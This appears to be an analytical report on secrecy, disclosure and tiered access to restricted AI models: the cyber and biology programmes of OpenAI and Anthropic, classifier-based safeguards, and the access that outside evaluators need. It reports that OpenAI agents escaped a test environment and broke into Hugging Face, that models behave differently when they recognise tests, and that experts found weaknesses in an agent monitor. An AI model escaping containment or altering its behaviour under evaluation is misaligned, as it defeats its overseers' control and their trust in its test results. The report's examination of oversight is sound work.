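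In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. When they wanted to test an idea, they described an experiment and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. By 1967 they had a design that, according to later accounts, the laboratory considered workable. The physicists never had to obtain the material for a bomb or build one, and the laboratory's answers spared them a large programme of real tests. The experiment is good evidence that capable people could design a weapon without a leak, but weak evidence about how soon they could have had one.

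In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to print an article by the writer Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced this together without access to secret documents. The government went to court, and in March a federal judge blocked publication while the case continued, because a mistaken ruling for the magazine might be irreversible. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

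The injunction delayed publication by about half a year. The lawsuit also created an attention hazard by drawing worldwide notice to a little-known article. More than one outsider had reached much the same result, so silencing one could gain very little time.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) offers a reason to be less alarmed by such disclosures. It argues that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Drawing on interviews with American weapons scientists, it describes how designers learned from older colleagues and from tests which features of a design they could safely change. A stolen document would not contain most of this knowledge. The paper concludes that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, and the last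 experienced people retired without successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

Their view has some historical support. The Soviet Union had detailed reports from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet each took longer to test its first weapon than the United States had. But much of that time went into producing the nuclear material, so the comparison can't isolate the importance of skill. The designers interviewed may also have overrated their judgement, particularly when an end to testing threatened their profession.

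The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Nth Country physicists produced a design on paper, while MacKenzie and Spinardi are concerned with everything needed to make a dependable weapon from one. Secrecy about the basic ideas added little delay once several people could work them out. The scarcity of materials and practical skill probably added much more.

Software has no such second barrier. Blaze noted that building a version of the Clipper software that evaded the LEAF might take some expertise, but that other people could install it with little or no skill. A leaked program works as soon as somebody copies it, so a holder of software or model parameters has much less reason than a weapons laboratory to expect that a leak will be hard to use.

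### When disclosure helps defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire (2004) classifies disclosures by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. The table shows the four resulting combinations, with his names for them. Except for the street map, the examples apply his model to this section's cases.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
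|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: the design of a sound cipher | Information sharing: the TEA1 flaw before users can replace their radios |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: an ordinary street map | Military: a weapon design |

Swire also explains that secrecy loses its value faster when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. A covered pit may trap the first soldier who walks over it, but the rest of the patrol will go round. Secrecy lasts longer if the defender can keep changing the hidden part. Computer systems allow such changes, but they are otherwise poor places to hide a weakness because attackers can try repeatedly, learn and share what they find. Blaze could make tens of thousands of attempts at his own desk with no risk of arrest, and anyone could have copied the result. A spy who gets one look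 at a guarded missile site has far less opportunity to find a weakness.

Under the model, access tiers are useful when disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot, because the holder can gain something by telling defenders first. Midnight Blue did this by warning the authorities privately and publishing later. If disclosure would help defenders and give attackers little, the holder should publish, and if it would help only attackers, there is no reason to admit outside readers. But the holder has to estimate how much disclosure would help each side, and it is likely to underrate what outsiders could contribute because it has never seen their work.

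A case's place in the table can also change. Once TEA1's users have replaced their radios, details of the flaw will help attackers very little. If the best-equipped attackers already had the ciphers, publication helped them less than the table indicates, though it still helped ordinary criminals.

### Four questions to ask about a secret

Readers can ask four questions about any claim that something secret is safe. The table gives the answers for Clipper and for TETRA's original ciphers.

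| Question | Clipper | TETRA's original ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret? | The cipher, the master key and the details of the LEAF | The ciphers |
| Can the holder replace it after a leak? | Hardly, because it is built into every chip | Only with new ciphers and equipment that supports them |
| Who may check it? | Five cleared experts, and later Blaze with a borrowed card | Parties that the holder accepts as "bona fide" |
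| What may they report? | The experts, their conclusions without the workings; Blaze, anything he found | Very little, under a non-disclosure agreement |

Secrecy is least worrying when it covers something small that the holder can change quickly. If access to a hosted AI model leaks, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the developer can cancel the credentials, although this would not disable a stolen copy of the parameters. If the questions in a confidential AI safety test leak, the developer can write new ones at some expense. The need to hide the questions is therefore not a good reason to hide the test's method or results.

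What reviewers examine matters more than how many there are or how famous they are. The five Clipper reviewers were well qualified and had far more access than Blaze, but their published findings concerned the cipher, while he tested the feature the government most wanted to work. It helps to write down the claim that matters, in this case "investigators will be able to decrypt these calls", and then check whether any reviewer has addressed it.

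Reviewers also have to be free to publish bad news. The NSA couldn't veto Blaze's paper, and when executives at AT&T objected to it, the managers of Bell Laboratories supported him. If a holder can stop an unfavourable report, a favourable one is weak evidence, because readers can't know whether others were suppressed. If reviewers promise a second report and it never appears, the parts they left for later remain unreviewed as far as the public can tell.

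## How do AI companies tier access to restricted models?

A company that hosts its own AI model can set safeguards for each account and relax them for customers it has vetted, so two customers may get different answers to the same question. An access tier may change what a model refuses, which models a customer can choose, or both. These newer schemes distinguish between customers as well as models. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages from the smallest version to the largest in 2019, anyone could download each version once it was out.

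### One model, different refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests and also run classifiers, separate programs that scan for signs of danger. Retraining produces a new version of the model, which takes time and testing. A classifier is easier to adjust because it runs outside the model, so a developer can loosen it for approved accounts only.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares answers to a request for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was already public and affected React, a widely used tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards either stopped with a warning or offered something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

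OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused, even for the vetted defender, and instead offered a way to check systems the defender owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for a smaller group under stricter verification, wrote a program to attack live targets, but the successful attack it described was on a local test server. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate its policy but don't measure how consistently the safeguards enforce it.

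On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations and published the test results in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship, with no extra training. On a set of questions about dangerous biology, Astra refused 29.2 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent.

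Astra also scored lower on these questions, 63.3 per cent against 78.3, when refusals earned no credit. The 15-point difference in scores is smaller than the 20-point difference in refusals, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that Astra has less biological knowledge. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, because a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 85.0 per cent on that measure, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI takes as a sign of high biological capability. A thief who copied either model's parameters would get the same model, whichever tier the copy came from.

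A specialist model can also differ in its training. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the previous biology model as GPT-5.5 with further training. That earlier model refused only 1.8 per cent of the same questions, so biologists who moved to the newer one got more refusals but also better results on research tasks, such as a rise in the medicinal chemistry score from 28.9 to 49.6 per cent.

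### Why companies favour defenders

A company that considers only how someone might misuse an answer will refuse too often, because it ignores how refusals hurt defenders. Attackers who can't use the company's model may turn to a slightly less capable open-weight model, steal a better one or, if they work for a state, build their own. Defenders who follow the rules then face attackers with better tools. To avoid this, a developer can use a strategy called differential access, choosing who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

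The strategy restricts access more tightly as capabilities become more dangerous. A developer promotes access to a low-risk capability, perhaps by releasing it openly or by paying for important defenders to adopt it. For a riskier capability, the developer manages access by vetting and monitoring users. The developer denies access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, such as one that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state's hackers, and admits only a few chosen defenders. Organizations without access can still benefit. For instance, the developer or a government could use the model to run simulated attacks on a hospital's network and tell the hospital what weaknesses they found.

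To decide how strict to be, the developer rates the model's skill in several areas of cybersecurity, on a scale from none to that of a well-resourced state, and uses the highest rating. It then considers how securely each possible recipient could use the model and how much harm would follow from an attack on that recipient. A large maker of operating systems can use the model securely, and an attack on it would do a lot of harm. A water company may be just as important to the people it supplies, but have too few staff to use the model or protect its login. Strict tiers can therefore widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. One remedy is to admit suppliers whose work protects many small customers.

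A model's skill is only a rough measure of its risk. A model that is excellent at detecting intruders is less worrying than one that is equally good at breaking in, and many skills help both attackers and defenders. Developers still rate models by skill because predicting real harm is much harder. They would have to guess how fast attackers would adopt the model, how much adopting it would cost and how defenders would respond.

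Security researchers without a large employer are hard to place in this ranking. They may have weaker account security than a bank, but their findings can protect everyone who uses a piece of software. A natural compromise is a middle tier in which the model will prove that a flaw is real but won't plan an attack on a named target. OpenAI and Anthropic both set roughly this limit for individuals in 2026.

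### The cyber tiers in late 2026

OpenAI calls its tiers Daybreak, and Anthropic's are part of its Cyber Verification Program. The table gives both companies' terms and the month they apply to.

| Tier | Terms as of | Work covered | Who may apply | What an individual can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard access | November 2026 | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | No application needed | The whole tier |
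| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | November 2026 | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals, businesses, governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | November 2026 | Authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses and other enterprises | Nothing by application, though OpenAI allows exceptions |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | Red-tier work with a specialist model | Red organisations, by separate approval | Nothing |
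| Anthropic, Defense Access | October 2026 | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on its newest models, for that person only |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | October 2026 | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Nothing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | October 2026 | Attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Nothing |

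The two companies' offers to individuals differ more than the table may suggest. Anthropic includes Mythos, its most powerful model line for security work, in every tier, so a bug hunter with Defense Access can use it for defensive work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI lets individuals use its newest flagship, but with the same safeguards that apply to everyone else.

### How Daybreak works

Daybreak's tiers grew out of a pilot that OpenAI announced on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that earlier restrictions had hindered honest work. It expected other providers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar capabilities soon, so it wanted defenders to get its best tools first. The pilot included an invitation-only level for teams that needed more permissive models, and OpenAI set aside $10 million of free usage for defensive work.

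By May the scheme had the three levels in the React example. From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals with access to the most capable and permissive models to turn on stronger protection against phishing.

Under the terms OpenAI now sets for Daybreak, what a user gets depends on both the tier and the model.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
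| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Under the exception for GPT-6 Astra, a researcher with Blue approval gets fewer refusals if their employer also has Red approval. An independent researcher with Blue approval who does the same work gets the usual refusals. OpenAI may reason that an employer with Red approval supervises its staff, but the exception means that researchers can't tell from their Blue approval alone what Astra will answer.

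OpenAI asks applicants to describe their organisation, its security skills, the defensive work they want help with and the account they expect to use. Individuals must be at least 18. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These criteria are broad, so applicants can't easily tell in advance how much evidence will be enough. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

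Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator first enables it for particular staff or projects. The user then turns it on for a request, with a switch in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, or a setting in the program that calls the model. If approval relaxed the safeguards everywhere, and a company used one OpenAI account for both security work and a chatbot on its website, any visitor could get an exploit from the chatbot. An approved researcher who still gets refusals may have left the switch off.

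OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak, passing other people's requests to it or building it into a product for outsiders. Otherwise, a reseller's customers would get the relaxed safeguards without vetting by OpenAI. Companies that want to serve clients must go through a separate partner programme.

Users also accept a policy against cyber abuse. They must own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them, though OpenAI will often have to rely on their word for this.

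The highest level arrived on 5 November. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that the new model would go first to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity checks and closer monitoring of risky requests. OpenAI claims that it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, people outside the tier now lack access to a more capable model, whereas in May the restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, differed from the public one mainly in refusing fewer requests.

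OpenAI officials told reporters that GPT-6 had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and written exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. They said the software's owners had received reports of all the flaws and fixed them. Defenders want the model because it can find and exploit such flaws, and OpenAI limits access to it for the same reason.

Monitoring has led to a dispute with individual users. In late October OpenAI began telling Blue members that it would use data from their sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing it. Users worried that the company would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Security researchers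 often handle unpatched flaws, so even logs that OpenAI keeps only for safety are sensitive.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic's first restricted security programme, Project Glasswing, gave roughly 50 partner organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

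Anthropic admitted partners mainly on the basis of how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model, but access to Mythos has still leaked. Hardly any independent researcher could qualify by working on other people's software. Someone who maintains a widely used open-source program might, and Anthropic planned to give such maintainers priority in later expansions.

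According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, reporting and repairing them. More people looking for flaws would add to that backlog, which weakens one argument for wider access. The case for admitting the people who have to repair the flaws is stronger, though, because the model can also write fixes.

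Anthropic didn't expect a short list to be enough for long. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, and that many rivals would have comparable models within six to twelve months. But it admitted that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and knew of no other company that had. In the meantime, it planned to enlarge the Cyber Verification Program.

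Anthropic's programme previously had a single level, which covered Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October the company replaced that level with three tiers and added the Mythos line. More dangerous work requires more evidence.

For Defense Access, an individual shows an original passport or other government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and that it replaces, at least every seven days, the keys its software uses to reach the model, so a stolen key would soon stop working. From 15 December 2026, organisations need stronger protection against phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys.

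Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. A one-person business cannot qualify this way because it has only one tester.

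A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must show that the company runs a serious security programme. Someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. The team also needs evidence of its skill, such as certificates, published research or a redacted internal test report.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with someone other than the applicant. A link to a public register helps, but a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes credentials harder to fake, but it also favours people whose achievements appear in such registers. A skilled tester whose clients insist on confidentiality may have little to link to.

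Specialized Access is for authorised attack tests on power grids, flight operating systems, interbank transfer systems and the like. Applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each case with the US government. Running important infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need help with defence.

Anthropic also limits how many people at an organisation can have access. An organisation may give Red Team Access to up to 75 people and Specialized Access to up to 25, all from the team named in its application. Defense Access has no default limit. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it complies. Because the rule is automatic, it works even if nobody notices the breach, but it can't detect two people sharing an account.

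Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, which helps honest applicants who left out a document but also gives impostors a chance to try again with a more convincing story.

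Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their usage data unless their organisation has an exemption. In every tier, the company bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Few serious attackers will state such a purpose, so Anthropic needs the retained data to infer intent from what users do.

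Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about how approved users may serve clients. With separate approval, a security firm's staff can use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm may also sell a defensive product built on Claude if customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests. Independent bug hunting under a company's public reward scheme counts as internal use and needs no further approval, but working for a paying client does.

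### Biology has fewer openings

Anthropic's programme for approved security researchers changes only the cyber safeguards, so it gives them no extra help with dangerous biology. OpenAI also handles biology separately, under rules that are much more restrictive for people working alone.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a preview for what it called qualified customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to organisations that did legitimate research, worked to improve human health and had strong security. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

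OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access for approved organisations. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older 5.5 model. Research covers work at the frontier of biology and gives a limited set of organisations the newest model. Organisations with Discovery access must pass a further review to move to Research.

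OpenAI monitors organisations with Discovery access more strictly than those with Research access, which have passed a harder review. This is reasonable if the review works, and it spares trusted laboratories some interruptions. But an approved laboratory may still employ someone dangerous, as in the FBI's account of the anthrax letters.

OpenAI requires customers of GPT-Rosalind-6 to restrict it to authorised users and have a qualified person review its results before they influence experiments, publications or important decisions, Infobae reports. Applicants need a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use and proper internal controls. OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance checks on applicants outside government. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

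OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced a cheaper way for university laboratories to get access on 15 October. Laboratories that pass the review get up to 30 free places for up to a year, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), a Russian news report. The plan is open only to laboratories at US universities, and the lead scientist has to apply. Approval covers only that laboratory, so a university email address isn't enough by itself. A virologist at a small public laboratory in a poorer country has to seek access through an employer with a business agreement instead.

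Rosalind Biodefense has broader eligibility rules. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to pay for trusted developers to use the model to build defences against biological threats. One of the first developers was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also extended access to public health and biodefence partners, including the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines against epidemics.

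OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is open to applicants from any country, including universities, non-profits, small and medium-sized companies and "other qualified research teams". An independent group might fit the last category. It would have to explain who is involved, what they plan to do and where, and how they would share the results, handle biosecurity and control access. OpenAI prefers projects that share their results for public benefit. It gives no detailed feedback on rejected proposals, so an independent group may not learn whether it was rejected for its idea or its lack of institutional backing.

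OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another arrangement, in which select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company can get more detailed answers from its models on dual-use topics. OpenAI first considers an institution's biosafety, security and intended use, and it still blocks help with weapons. Institutions request an application through their account representative, so a researcher who isn't already a large customer has no representative to ask.

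Anthropic may have something similar. *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, mentions an access programme for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1 and credits the programme partly to the US government. This is a passing remark by an outsider, so it is much weaker evidence than a company's published terms.

The difference between security and biology probably reflects how the work is done as well as how dangerous it is. Anyone with a computer can look for software flaws, and companies regularly pay strangers who report them. Most laboratory biology takes place in institutions that can vouch for their staff. This reasoning applies less to computational biologists, who may not need a laboratory.

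### What outsiders have tested

Most public information about these tiers, including refusal rates, numbers of flaws and target review times, comes from the companies. Their published terms are good evidence of what they promise, but weaker evidence of how reviewers decide or how a model responds to approved users.

AppSec Santa's same-afternoon approval offers a small outside check on Anthropic's review times, but it is a single case from before the October changes.

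Outside specialists have done more to test the safeguards themselves. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the same model under several sets of safeguards. One version had the biological classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had all the safeguards that ordinary customers would face.

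The most important finding was that, when tested, the model's refusals to help someone evade the screening of dangerous orders came almost entirely from the classifiers rather than its own training. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused more often because of their training. Every version with full safeguards refused every time.

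This matters for tiered access because developers grant it partly by relaxing classifiers. If the model's training does little to make it refuse, an approved user, or an impostor with that user's login, faces a much weaker barrier than the developer may assume. SecureBio's test covered one task on an early version, so it doesn't show what approved customers could get from the released model. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even with the classifiers off.

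## What do outside researchers need to test AI safety claims?

A less restrictive model lets security testers do more of their own work, but it doesn't equip them to check the developer's claims about the model's safety. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, treats access for cyber defenders, who use models in their own work, as separate from access for independent evaluators, who test whether a model is safe and secure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. An assessment isn't much use unless it can also prove a claim wrong.

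Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help anyone make a nerve agent. Ordinary use of the model, such as designing medicines, may never show whether that is true. To test the claim, an evaluator has to ask for the nerve agent repeatedly, disguising the request in many ways, and these requests look like an attack to the developer's monitoring software.

### Six levels of access

The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from the least to the most revealing.

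| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Does the product refuse this request? | Did the model refuse, or a separate filter? |
| Output probabilities | How close did the model come to complying? | Why did it come that close? |
| A version without safeguards | What could someone do with the model after getting past them? | How hard is it to get past them? |
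| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring out a hidden ability? | Did the developer's own training put it there? |
| Internal activations or weights | Does the model show an internal sign of recognising a test? | What in its training taught it to do so? |
| Training records | Did training reward the bad behaviour, and when did it begin? | Do staff follow the company's safety rules? |

Researchers who send ordinary queries are testing the whole product, including the classifiers around the model, so they can't tell which part produced a refusal. SecureBio could trace some of GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals to its classifiers only because it also tested versions with the classifiers switched off.

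As it writes, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with "Sorry" but had given "Sure" a 10 per cent chance. Roughly one in ten people who sent the same request would get an answer that began with "Sure". A researcher who can see the probabilities can learn this from a single query.

For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. These notes can reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out.

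Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Maiwald and colleagues used it to restore the virus knowledge that filtering had kept out of their protein models. A successful attempt proves that someone can bring out an ability, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that nobody can, because a person with better data or more patience might still manage it.

Someone who holds a model's weights can read its activations (the numbers it calculates internally as it works on a request), calculate output probabilities and fine-tune the model. The weights don't let them test a classifier that runs on the developer's servers, so they also need to send ordinary queries to the product.

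Training records matter because some dangers arise before there is a finished product to test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator needs to interview staff and see internal documents to examine those, and none of the six levels provides this access. Apollo Research would gain business if companies took its advice, but the Hugging Face attack is a strong example in its favour.

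### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 independent queries and gets no dangerous answers. If each query had a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The chance would be even lower at higher failure rates, so statisticians call 1 per cent the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

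That bound still allows about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. For small failure rates, the bound after n clean tests is roughly 3/n, so an evaluator would need about three million clean tests to lower it to one in a million. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the 300 tests can't establish that.

The calculation also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, but attackers don't choose their queries at random. If only one wording in 100,000 gets past the safeguards, a random sample of 300 wordings would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time. But attackers, as Swire pointed out, learn from each attempt and tell one another what works, so many people may soon be using that wording.

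Even an attacker without such skill is more likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A developer can limit repeated attempts by banning accounts, so the number of tries an attacker gets matters as much as the failure rate.

The model may also behave differently during a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If a model recognises the 300 queries as a test, passing them all may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

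Skilled people trying to break a system therefore provide more useful evidence about attackers than a large set of fixed questions. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If they had found none, OpenAI could have claimed only that the system withstood two experts for three weeks. That claim is harder to quantify than a failure rate, but it is closer to what people need to know about an attacker.

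### Early proposals for access and protection

The argument over access began when companies stopped releasing their best models openly. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) noted that it was hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research when companies kept models closed for commercial and safety reasons. They investigated what access researchers needed and distinguished sampling a model's answers from inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying it. A developer can use these distinctions to grant only the access a study requires. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that "black-box" access, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit.

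Researchers also feared punishment. A person who tests safeguards in good faith may break a company's terms of use, and the company could close their account or sue them. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, meaning a promise by companies not to close the accounts of good-faith testers or sue them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended something similar, along with fast-track appeals for researchers and stable versions of models. Researchers need stable versions because they can't repeat an experiment if the company has quietly replaced the model.

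Software companies have already promised legal protection to people who look for security flaws. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations. Researchers had to stay within the systems the policy covered, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The policy is about security vulnerabilities, so a researcher who got a model to give a dangerous answer could not safely assume that it applied.

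A safe harbour is especially valuable to independent researchers because it protects conduct, whoever the researcher works for. However, it doesn't provide the higher levels of access in the table, because permission to test a product doesn't include its weights or training records.

By 2026 a few organisations had much deeper access than anyone could count on when these early proposals were written. METR had such access for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies then began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Rules have developed more slowly. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't settle what that means in practice.

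### Keeping shared access secure

Each evaluator given privileged access is another route through which a model could be stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a May 2026 paper from a task force at RUSI, classifies the threats and offers an "Access–Risk Matrix" to help developers identify and reduce the risks of letting outsiders work with sensitive models. The main dangers are theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon. Hurel and colleagues also recommend time limits on access, incident reporting and regular reviews of the rules as threats change.

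A developer can cancel a stolen login but can't take back a stolen copy of the weights. It therefore makes sense to let evaluators study weights only on the developer's own machines, even if a remote login is enough for queries.

Attackers target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and, in a later incident, had systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed that they had reached no sensitive information. A small non-profit may find it hard to match the security of the company it examines. This is a reasonable argument for on-site work, though working on-site also gives the company more control over what the evaluator can do.

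Hurel and colleagues want secure access to support innovation rather than constrain it. Their framework can help a developer and an evaluator agree on precautions, but it can't make a reluctant developer grant access.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The table lists the terms of three arrangements that followed.

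| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI chooses the materials and the staff available for interview | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
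| Publication | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that METR's staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic plans three tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

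Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a non-profit with its own funding would.

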